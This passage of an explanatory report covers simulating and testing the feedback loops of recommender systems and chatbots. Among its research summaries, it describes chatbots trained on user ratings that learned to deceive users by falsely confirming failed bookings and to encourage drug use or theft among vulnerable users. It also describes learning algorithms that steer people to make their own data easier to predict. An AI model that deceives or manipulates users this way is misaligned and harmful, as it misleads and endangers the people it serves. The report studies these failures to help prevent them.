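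One combination of values is a configuration. For each configuration, the tool simulates the system step by step and stores the inputs, decisions and state of the population, which together form a trace. Chance affects every trace, so the tool repeats the simulation with new random draws, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. It stops when

1.96 · s / (x̄ · √m) < 0.05

where m is the number of traces so far, x̄ (x-bar) is their average unfairness score and s is the standard deviation of that score. In other words, the 95% margin of error has to be less than 5% of the average. If s is a tenth of the average, 16 traces are enough, but if it is half the average, the tool needs 385. The rule controls only the error from random draws, so a simulation with a wrong environment model can satisfy it just as easily.

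The score for a trace is usually the largest increase in unfairness above its starting level. *FairSense* then fits a linear regression that predicts this score from the values in each configuration and from the products of pairs of values, since two factors can have a joint effect. The main result of this sensitivity analysis is the share of the variation in scores that each factor explains. The tool treats a factor as important if its share is at least 1%.

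The number of configurations grows quickly as options are added, so the tool can also use a smaller set in which every pair of values appears at least once. With ten yes-or-no options, 12 configurations can cover every pair, while covering every combination takes 1,024. In the lending case below, 135 of the 768 configurations gave nearly the same ranking of factors as the full set, in 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

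### The three FairSense cases

| Case | Configurations | Traces | Average unfairness from first to last step | Factor with the largest share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Increase of 3.2% | Lending rule, 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 1,780 | 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of machine-learning model, 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | 2,304 | 0.7% to 21.5% | Discovery rate outside hot spots, 69% |

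In the lending case, *FairSense* compared a profit-maximising bank with one that followed equal opportunity, and measured the gap between Black and White applicants' approval rates. The gap grew less under the profit-maximising bank. The cost of a default to the bank explained another 9% of the variation, and its interaction with the lending rule explained a further 9%. Assumptions about how far scores rise or fall mattered much less.

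The second case concerns software that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. A patient with a high score may receive too little pain relief and visit more doctors, and those visits can raise the score further. The simulation measured the gap between the average scores of men and women. Nearly all the variation in this gap came from the choice of model, either a neural network or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The gap grew more with XGBoost. None of the assumptions about patients' or doctors' behaviour reached the 1% threshold.

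The policing case used synthetic crimes and a PredPol-style model that marked 50 hot spots a day. Unfairness here means that the relative number of hot spots differs between districts. The simulated police discovered 80–100% of incidents in hot spots and 20–50% elsewhere, depending on the configuration. The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation in unfairness, and the rate inside them explained 5%. Unfairness fell when police discovered more crime outside hot spots and rose when they discovered more inside them.

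These shares depend partly on the ranges the researchers chose, because a factor that varies more can explain more. The outside rate varied over 30 percentage points and the hot-spot rate over 20. The regression coefficients imply that, with equal spreads, the outside rate would still explain about seven times as much variation as the hot-spot rate, instead of 15 times as much.

However, a factor that never varies gets no share, even if it matters a great deal. All 105 policing configurations used the same forecasting model and the same 50 hot spots. According to the coefficients, raising the outside discovery rate from 20% to 50% lowers the unfairness score by only about 10 percentage points, so much of the average 21-point rise would probably remain. The model or the number of hot spots might be responsible for the rest, but the analysis could not show whether they were. It ranked assumptions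 about the environment and did not compare software designs.

### Ranking designs without exact forecasts

*FairSense* argues that an environment model need not be perfectly accurate, since the aim is to find out which choices matter, not to predict exact outcomes. This is reasonable for some kinds of error. For example, a simulation that understates the effect of every design by half still correctly identifies the worst design.

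In a feedback loop, though, a modest error can also change the ranking of designs. Suppose design A has a direct effect of 10 minutes and a gain of 0.5, while design B has a direct effect of 6 minutes and a gain of 0.8. Their total effects are 20 and 30 minutes. If a simulation sets both gains 0.3 too low, it forecasts 12.5 minutes for A and 12 for B, which reverses the ranking.

Trying a range of gains would reveal this problem, which is the best argument for the method. However, it helps only with uncertainties the developer has thought of. The lending simulation can vary how far a default lowers a credit score, but it does not include applicants who give up after repeated rejections, so it cannot show whether they would change the ranking.

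The choice of outcome measure can also change which bank ranks as fairer. The score subtracts the starting level of unfairness, so a bank whose approval gap stays at 30 percentage points scores 0. A bank whose gap grows from 5 to 12 points scores 7, which is worse, even though its gap is smaller at every step. The finding that profit maximisation is fairer in the long run is therefore about how much the gap grows, and does not establish that the gap is smaller.

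*FairSense* has not been tested against real-world outcomes. A full test would require deploying every configuration, which its developers call extremely challenging and ethically questionable. Its results agree with those of earlier analytical models, but those models share some of its assumptions, so the agreement cannot replace a real-world test.

### Learning how preferences shift

Instead of inventing a rule for how recommendations change people's tastes, a developer can try to learn one from past behaviour. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a new recommender is deployed:

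1. Collect records of what an existing recommender showed each user and what the user chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from that history. Preferences are not visible, so an assumed choice rule converts each estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, which the records can confirm or contradict.
3. Let the new recommender make suggestions to a simulated copy of the user, and draw a choice from the predicted probabilities.
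4. Add that choice to the history, estimate the preferences again and repeat.

Many repetitions give a range of paths that a user's preferences could take under the new recommender.

The developer then has to judge whether a shift is a problem, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes the developer is willing to trust. One candidate is how preferences would change if recommendations were random. For each item chosen, the method subtracts its value to the user under the safe preferences from its value under the shifted ones, then adds these differences into a penalty. If a user would value a video at 0.9 after months with the new recommender but at 0.4 after months of random recommendations, that video adds 0.5 to the penalty. A large total is a reason to investigate but does not prove harm, because a list of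 safe shifts will leave out many harmless ones.

In a test with simulated users, the learned model predicted preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rules. It also distinguished between recommenders. One trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point and scored 35% worse on the safety measure than one that optimised only for the next choice. This second recommender pushed preferences the same way, though less strongly, and scored 40% worse than a version trained to avoid large shifts.

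The method has two demanding requirements. The assumed choice rule has to be roughly right, or a change in clicking habits will appear in the network's output as a change in taste. The old records should also come from many different recommenders, because the network must predict responses to sequences of suggestions that do not appear in them.

### Unit tests for the learning algorithm

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces two very small tests of whether a learning algorithm learns to steer, that is, to lower its error by making people easier to predict. The paper calls them "unit tests", a software engineering term for quick checks of one component.

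In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is always 0 and 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 in the next round, which makes it perfectly predictable. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended answer gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the error on that number but removes all the error on the first, for a total of 1.25. An algorithm fails the test to the extent that it learns to do this.

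The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces its current reward and increases its next one. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should never learn to cooperate.

Models trained in the ordinary way passed, but adding population-based training, a common way to tune a model's settings, often led to failure. This method trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. A model that has made its own later data easier to predict looks better when the models are compared, so it gets copied even though the stated goal hasn't changed. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, also failed the second test in some cases.

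Krueger and colleagues remedied the problem in both tests by moving each model to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did.

These tests require few enough resources that developers can repeat them whenever they change the training method. They can show that an algorithm tends to exploit a feedback loop, but they do not estimate how strong the loop will be with real users. An algorithm that passes can still cause harm, since the short-sighted recommender tested by Carroll and colleagues shifted preferences even though it did not plan ahead.

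### Validation on YouTube Music

Researchers have tested few of these simulations against later events. Chaney and colleagues used only simulated users, as did Carroll and colleagues, and *FairSense* was compared only with other models. The 2009 forecast of more concentrated sales was tested in the field. The most direct comparison is from Google. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated new YouTube Music users and then checked the forecasts against real users.

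New users of the app see a scrolling list of artists and select the ones they like. The list adapts to each selection, and users can stop at any time. The developers wanted to know how a new method of choosing which artists to show would affect how many artists users looked at and how many they selected before stopping.

Hsu and colleagues built their simulated users from records of people who had gone through an earlier version. One neural network generated a user's tastes from a location and device type. It learned to do this from the artists that real users played most in their first weeks on the app. A second network determined whether the user would select or skip each artist, and whether to continue.

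The simulated users then interacted with the real production software instead of a simplified copy. This matters for accuracy because many components besides the new algorithm affect what a person sees. Each simulated user had a test account, and a separate storage system kept their selections out of real users' data.

The main test was of a method that favoured artists with a high predicted chance of selection. The networks had learned only from users of the previous method. The table gives the change relative to the previous method for one region and device type, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

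| | Users | Artists selected | Artists viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 simulated | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

On both measures, the simulation came close to the results after launch, and closer than the live experiment did. But the effects were small, and the data after launch do not rule out that selections stayed the same. The launch figures also come from comparing users before and after the change, so they measure its effect only if nothing else altered users' behaviour.

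The simulation's narrow intervals can mislead because they account only for random differences between simulated users. Adding more simulated users narrows the intervals but does not reduce errors in the networks.

### A test of the ranking claim

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a simulation can rank designs correctly. A setting, λ, controlled how strongly the list favored covering a wide range of artists. They simulated nine values, picked the two most promising, 0.05 and 0.2, and added a third, 0.001, that was roughly neutral in the simulation. They then compared all three with the existing setting in a large live experiment.

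For artists selected, the simulation predicted changes of +0.07%, +0.84% and +2.35% for the values 0.001, 0.05 and 0.2. The live results were −0.12%, +0.75% and +0.79%, which ranked the three values in the same order. For artists viewed, the simulation got the order wrong, predicting the largest increase for 0.001 when only 0.2 produced an increase in the live experiment.

This only weakly supports the claim that simulations can rank designs. A random guess puts three designs in the right order one time in six, and all the live differences were small compared with their margins of error. The forecast for the best setting was also about three times too high. Some overestimation is likely whenever a developer picks the highest of several noisy forecasts, because the highest tends to be one that chance has raised.

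### From one session to a long-run loop

Choosing artists is much easier to forecast than a feedback loop. Each person chooses once, usually in a short session. The simulated users' tastes stay the same, and the test ends before the app's recommendations can affect months of listening. No model retrains on their choices, and musicians have no time to respond. The study therefore validated a forecast of the direct effect a but provided no evidence about the gain g.

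A simulator that is accurate for one session may be inaccurate after 50 retrainings, because errors can build up. Each round's simulated choices become the next round's training data, so a small mistake in the choice rule affects the model, which then shows users different items and takes the simulation further from anything in the original records.

A developer could check this by comparing the simulated choices with real ones, month by month. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated months that the real Amazon and Last.fm records also cover, and they used those records to set how many items each person consumed per day. The comparison would show how quickly the simulated and real choices diverge under the recommenders that people actually had.

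### Why a good match with past data is not enough

Simulations that match past data perfectly can still give different predictions for a new recommender. Suppose 20% of an app's recommendations have always been sport videos, and users click on 10% of the sport videos they see. Two simulations could both reproduce this. In the first, users have a fixed interest in sport and always click on 10% of the sport videos. In the second, exposure creates interest, and the click rate is always half of sport's share of the recommendations.

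When sport makes up 20% of recommended videos, as it does under the old recommender, both simulations predict a 10% click rate on sport videos, so no amount of data from that recommender can show which simulation is more accurate. If a new recommender raises the share to 60%, the first simulation still predicts a 10% click rate, while the second predicts 30%. For every 100 recommended videos, that is 6 clicks on sport in the first simulation and 18 in the second. After retraining, the recommender in the second simulation would probably recommend even more sport.

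Hsu and colleagues suggest two conditions for trusting a simulator's predictions about a new design. The simulator's training data should contain a reasonable variety of behaviour, and the new design should not differ radically from those that produced the data. They attribute their good results to meeting both conditions. The second condition limits the simulator's use for forecasting feedback effects, because the designs that most need a forecast are often those that differ most from the old system.

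If a simulation overrates a design, a live test will reveal the mistake, but if it underrates one, the developer may discard the design and never find out. For harmful effects, underestimation is the riskier error, because a design that seems less harmful than it is can reach real users. A developer can reduce this risk by also simulating the design under at least one pessimistic set of assumptions that fits the old data equally well, such as one in which exposure creates interest. The developer can then launch only if the design is acceptable under that set too.

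## Simulated and recruited users for testing chatbots

A short rule can describe the simulated users of a recommender because they choose from a list, but a chatbot's users can write anything, and each message depends on the reply before it. Developers therefore test a chatbot before release by having a language model play the user, or by paying people to use the chatbot for one session to several weeks. A language model can play thousands of users overnight, including people it would be unethical to expose to an untested chatbot. Recruited people give real reactions, but they cost more and take longer.

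### How a language model plays a user

The most common simulator is an ordinary language model with a written instruction. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tell the model that it is a human user, give it a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, and ask it not to be too detailed. The chatbot does not see the goal. The two models take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or reaches a limit of five exchanges. That limit covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models.

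Developers can add a persona, which may be a single line ("be impatient") or a page describing the user's age, occupation, worries and habits. Within one conversation, the transcript serves as the simulated user's memory. For memory across conversations, the program must keep a separate record, update it and add it to the instruction. *E2Sim* (2026) keeps such a record of each person's goals, interests and activities over 60 simulated days, so that earlier actions affect later ones.

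A reaction rule converts the conversation into something the developer can measure, such as a rating, a decision to return or a change of opinion. Often the rule is to ask a language model how the simulated person would rate the reply. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) instead uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that represents the person's beliefs and changes after each message. This simulator scored 81 on a measure of human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for language models with ordinary instructions.

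The main alternative to role-play is fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on messages from real users. This requires a large collection of past conversations, and the simulator learns how people behaved towards the chatbots of that time.

### A rehearsal of training on users' ratings

Some companies train chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reproduced this kind of training with simulated users. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Those for therapy conversations included a profile of the user's problem, its history, and the user's habits of thought and character. One simulated user is an IT manager who has smoked for over 25 years, has just learned he has high blood pressure, and asks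 whether it is too late to quit.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Each round of the loop had three steps:

1. The current chatbot talks to a sample of simulated users, and a second language model predicts how each user would rate the replies.
2. The program treats the conversations with the highest ratings as thumbs-up examples and those with the lowest as thumbs-down examples.
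3. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. The new version then goes back to step 1.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted to hear it. In another setting, users asked it to book travel or tickets, but its booking tool always returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

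In the first therapy experiment, every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. Williams and colleagues then repeated the experiment with only 2% of users doing so and the rest reacting more sensibly. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits among the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart by their profiles, even in a version that did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

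Averages hide the targeting of vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot gives harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful advice is only 2%. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. The researchers mixed examples from safety datasets into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The harmful therapy advice decreased only slightly, but the chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped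 the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The experiment shows what this kind of training does when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated ratings and chose situations where they expected trouble. They argue that the exact share matters little if 2% is enough to produce the harmful behaviour. This behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 was a later, similar case, but one case is weak validation.

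The test also left out part of the feedback loop. The chatbot adapted to its users' ratings, but conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and no users returned changed by earlier conversations. Users did not become more dependent on the chatbot over months or leave after bad advice. If real users become more dependent, the developer also has to estimate an individual feedback loop, and if they leave, a sampling feedback loop.

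### Loops inside a single conversation

A chatbot can create a feedback loop without retraining, because each reply influences the user's next message, which becomes part of the chatbot's input. Dohnány et al. argue that chatbots' habits and people's biases can reinforce each other in this way over long conversations. They suggest that this may strengthen vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, deepen their attachment to the chatbot and increase their isolation.

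*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) looked for feedback loops using simulated users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities. Replies that seemed supportive individually could reinforce the user's problem when repeated. Many conversations became more worrying as they went on, and the pattern depended on both the vulnerability and what the user wanted from the chatbot. A test that scores one reply at a time would miss most of this.

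Such a loop can also run much faster than one that depends on retraining. If each exchange counts as a round, a loop with a gain of 0.9 could reach 90% of its final effect within one conversation of 21 exchanges, whereas a loop that depends on weekly retraining would take months. A simulation that stops after five exchanges would show less than half of the final effect.

Some recent work has psychologists play vulnerable users in conversations with chatbots. *SimAI* (2026) instead used 42 simulated users to test GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for behaviour that might contribute to psychosis. According to the paper, its safety estimates are only as good as the simulator's clinical accuracy, and the results still need to be compared with experts' role-play and, where ethical, with real conversations.

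### Too cooperative and too positive

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people. They recruited 451 people to act as customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The table compares people with one of these models, GPT-4o.

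| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People blamed the agent more openly than simulated customers did when something went wrong. On a 0 to 100 index of overall resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models used as simulators overstated its performance.

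The most serious consequence for a feedback loop is that simulated users who forgive every mistake have no reason to leave, so the simulation will understate a sampling loop. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations in place of the customers. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again averaged 0.83 points higher than people's, on a scale with at most five options.

Simulators also overestimate how active users are. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, asked language models to predict the actions of 200 real users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, from three months of their records. The users took actions such as liking a video or buying a product less than 10% of the time, and the simulators overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. In customer-service chats, the simulated users rarely expressed the strong negative emotions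 that real ones did. A chatbot trained on such users would have few angry reactions to learn from.

Asking the simulator to be more difficult does not reliably solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Across the 31 models, general ability was also a poor predictor of how closely a simulator resembled people.

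### Too little variety

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) checked whether simulators reproduce the range of behaviour among real users. They took thousands of WildChat conversations about coding and writing, gave each user's goal to 24 simulators, and sorted the real and simulated behaviour into 500 clusters. They then measured how differently the two groups were spread across the clusters, with 0 meaning no difference. The best simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, while two sets of real users differed from each other by 0.028 and 0.020.

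When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding tasks, it rarely reproduced short, commanding messages, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that were uncommon among real users. Drawing conversations at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the difference on coding slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226. But many of the 24 simulators behaved alike, so if several of them give a developer the same forecast, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

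Simulated users also differ less from one another than real people do. Among the Kuaishou users studied by Chen and colleagues, behaviour varied 0.29 times as much within one person as between people. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so individuals were much harder to tell apart. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies that measured variation found less of it in language models than in human populations.

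A simulator's bias towards average users matters most when a small group drives the feedback loop, as the vulnerable 2% of users did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that size. A simulator with this bias may not produce such users, however many it generates. Williams and colleagues could study this group only because they wrote it into the simulation.

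Simulators also represent some groups less accurately than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the τ-bench shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. If people stop using an agent that keeps failing them, a simulation would miss part of that feedback loop, which is similar to the one that drives non-native speakers away from voice assistants.

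The same study found that the choice of simulator can change the result considerably. With the agent unchanged, the success rate on all 115 shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between tests could mistake a higher score for an improvement in the agent.

### Opinions that change in the wrong way

An individual loop depends on how people change, which is harder to simulate than how they write. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics, including a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person, given their demographic details, personality scores, initial opinion and the same comments.

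Five of the six models showed no significant bias towards either side in their predictions of people's final opinions. But all six failed to predict those opinions when they were not given people's real initial opinions. Demographic and personality details did not consistently help. The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, usually by a smaller amount, and chose neutral positions too often.

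Simulated users can match the average opinion change of real people but miss the largest changes. Suppose everyone starts at the midpoint of a five-point scale. After a conversation, 20% of real people move two points and 40% of simulated users move one point, while the rest of each group does not move. The average movement is 0.4 points in both groups, but a fifth of the real people now hold an extreme opinion and none of the simulated users do.

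In a long simulation, each round's final opinions become the starting opinions of the next. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which these opinions move further from those of real people and the models lose the realistic starting point they need. Their study tested only one round, so it does not show how fast this happens. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that longer simulations allow more possible life events, which makes unrealistic stories more likely. It also states that simulators are poorly suited to discovering risks absent from their training data.

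Synthetic users' interests may also change too slowly. Chen and colleagues measured how much the set of topics a person engaged with changed from one day to the next, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The average was 0.63 for users of the video app Kuaishou and 0.17 for synthetic users. However, the synthetic users came from a separate dataset of invented conversations, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between chatting and watching videos.

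### When the test changes the simulated person

Developers often want to compare an old chatbot with a new one. In an experiment with real users, random assignment makes the two groups similar. With simulated users, developers can give both chatbots the same persona, but Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this does not guarantee that both chatbots talk to the same simulated person.

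In one example, a language model simulates a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical detail and the other speaks more generally. The persona does not mention how fit the man is, so the model infers it from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other. If the second man is more satisfied, that may be because he is easier to please, not because his coach is better.

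To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something that the chatbot could not have changed, such as their race. The distance between the two groups is half the sum of the differences in the share giving each answer. For example, if 60% of users in one group and 45% in the other report having played sport at school, the distance is 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Small samples produce some distance by chance, so the developer should compare the result with the distance between two groups that used the same chatbot.

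Adding the missing fact to the persona reduces the bias if the fact is relevant to both the chatbot and the outcome. Less relevant details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the bias worse. This check is particularly useful for feedback loops, because a simulated person who changes to suit the chatbot can look like a user the chatbot has influenced.

### Validating a simulated user

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed social simulations built on language models and found that many studies relied only on subjective judgements of whether the simulation seemed believable. Even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that the results were accurate enough for the simulation's purpose. They argue that language models may make validation harder than it was for rule-based agents, because it is hard to trace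 why a model produced a particular response. A model may also repeat events from its training data instead of generating them from the simulated interactions.

*E2Sim* illustrates how far evaluations can be from forecasting feedback loops. In one 60-day simulation, it produced more storylines that an evaluator judged meaningful, and fewer near-identical actions, than four simpler methods. These are improvements in coherence, and they do not establish that real people's habits would develop the same way.

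A more demanding test of a simulator is to train an assistant with it and have people judge the result. Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. After training with role-playing users, the assistant won 51% of comparisons against its original version, which is no clear improvement. After training with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat users, it won 58%. The first assistant's scores had also risen during training, but only because it adapted to unrealistic simulated users.

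However, fine-tuning does not always make simulated users more realistic. Mehri and colleagues found that UserLM-8b, a model trained to write like users, came closest to real behaviour on writing tasks, though it had learned from the same collection of chats used for the comparison. On customer-service tasks, it scored only 62.0 on the index that Zhou and colleagues used, well below the best general models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. Developers therefore need to validate a simulator on the kind of conversation they want to forecast.

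### Trials with recruited people

A developer can measure users' reactions, one link of the feedback loop, instead of simulating them, by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), by Glickman and Sharot, reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with a biased AI system strengthened participants' own biases and changed how they made judgements. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people. This comparison helps developers forecast the loop because it shows how much the AI adds to the influence people already have on one another.

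*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, measured how people react to flattering advice about conflicts with others. Participants who received it became less willing to repair the conflict than those advised by a less sycophantic model. Yet in two studies, they rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain the drop in willingness to repair the conflict.

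Real people in these trials preferred a chatbot whose advice made them behave worse, which is evidence for a link that Williams and colleagues had to assume. A developer who trains on ratings would reward that advice, and one who tracks return visits might count it as a success. The trials measured only whether people intended to return, though, and people do not always do what they intend.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomised trial run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Measuring several outcomes together helps distinguish people who simply use a chatbot often from those who are becoming dependent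 on it.

Even a trial with 981 participants can miss harm to a small group. If 2% of people are vulnerable, the trial would include about 20 of them. Suppose a chatbot raises problematic use by one point in those 20 and has no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by only 0.02 points, which the trial would probably not detect. To detect the harm, researchers would have to recruit more vulnerable people or analyse them separately, which requires knowing who they are.

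### What recruited trials miss

People in a trial use the chatbot because researchers asked them to. After launch, users decide how often to talk to it and what about, and the heaviest users supply the most training data. If 5% of users send 50 messages a day and everyone else sends two, the heavy users write 57% of all messages. In a trial that asks everyone for the same amount of use, they would write only 5%.

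Letting participants choose how much they use a chatbot makes a trial more realistic but its results harder to interpret. If heavy users end up lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Randomly assigning participants to different chatbots avoids this problem when comparing the chatbots, but not when comparing heavy and light users of the same one.

Four weeks is also short for a feedback loop that depends on retraining or on changes in habits. A trial with a fixed chatbot has no retraining, so it can only measure how people respond to that version. People outside the trial don't have time to adapt either. Publishers will not rewrite their pages to suit a chatbot that only 981 people use, and friends who do not use it will not start relying on its advice.

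### Using trial results in a simulation

Simulations and trials work well together because a trial can measure reactions that the developer would otherwise have to assume. The developer can begin by giving each simulated user the initial opinions and habits of a real participant, which Pohl and colleagues found to be very important. Next, the developer adjusts the rule for how simulated users react until its results match the trial's, including the number of people who do not change at all. The developer should keep part of the trial data out of this process to check whether the simulator can predict results that were not used to adjust it.

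Evaluators can also estimate the gain within a user's habits from repeated measurements. Suppose that people with a new chatbot use it for 10 minutes more than a comparison group in the first week, 15 minutes more in the second and 17.5 minutes more in the third. The difference grew by 5 minutes and then by 2.5. Under the linear rule, the gain is the second increase divided by the first, or 0.5, and the difference will approach 20 minutes.

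This estimate is very sensitive to error. If the second figure were 16 minutes, the gain would be 0.25, and if it were 14, the gain would be 0.875. A two-minute difference in one week's figure therefore changes the forecast from about 1.3 times the direct effect to 8 times. More weeks of data and more participants would help.

When a feedback loop runs through retraining, the developer needs to measure how the chatbot changes users' messages and how those messages change the next version. Suppose a trial shows that when a chatbot sides with users in 10 percentage points more of its answers, the share of their messages that seek approval rises by 6 points. Suppose a separate experiment shows that raising the share of these messages in the training data by 10 points makes the next version side with users 12 points more often. The gain is then 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, and the total effect over repeated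 retraining is 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6, times the direct one.

If the trial's estimate of 6 points has a margin of error of 1.5 points, the gain lies between 0.54 and 0.90, and the total effect is between 2.2 and 10 times the direct effect. The developer should run the simulation across that whole range. Recruiting more people would make the trial's estimate more precise, but not the figure for retraining. The simulation would also be wrong if people reacted differently to later versions of the chatbot.

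## Estimates from the logs of an earlier deployment

A company that already runs a similar product can use its logs of what real users did, in addition to simulated or recruited users. However, those logs show how people responded to the old model, and the company needs to forecast how they will respond to a new one that acts differently. This difference does not matter for some systems. For example, a developer can run a new image classifier on old photos and count its mistakes, because the correct label of a photo does not depend on the classifier. But a user's click depends on what the old system showed, and the logs do not show what the user would have done if shown something else.

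Simple comparisons within the logs can mislead. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Users clicked on the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the top ad was strong, meaning it had a high predicted chance of a click, and on 6.2% of pages where it was weak, so a strong top ad seemed to help the ad below it. But among pages whose second ads had similar predicted chances, users clicked on the second ad less often when the top ad was strong (4.8% against 5.1% for weaker second ads, and 15.6% against 18.1% for stronger ones). The overall comparison probably misleads because shoppers click more on every ad and their searches also bring up stronger ads.

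### Weighting old records

Importance weighting avoids this problem if the old system made some of its choices at random and recorded the probabilities. It counts a record more heavily if the new system would choose the same action more often:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · P_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, xᵢ is the information the system had about the user, aᵢ is the action it took, and yᵢ is the result, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The fraction is the ratio of the two systems' probabilities of taking that action for that user.

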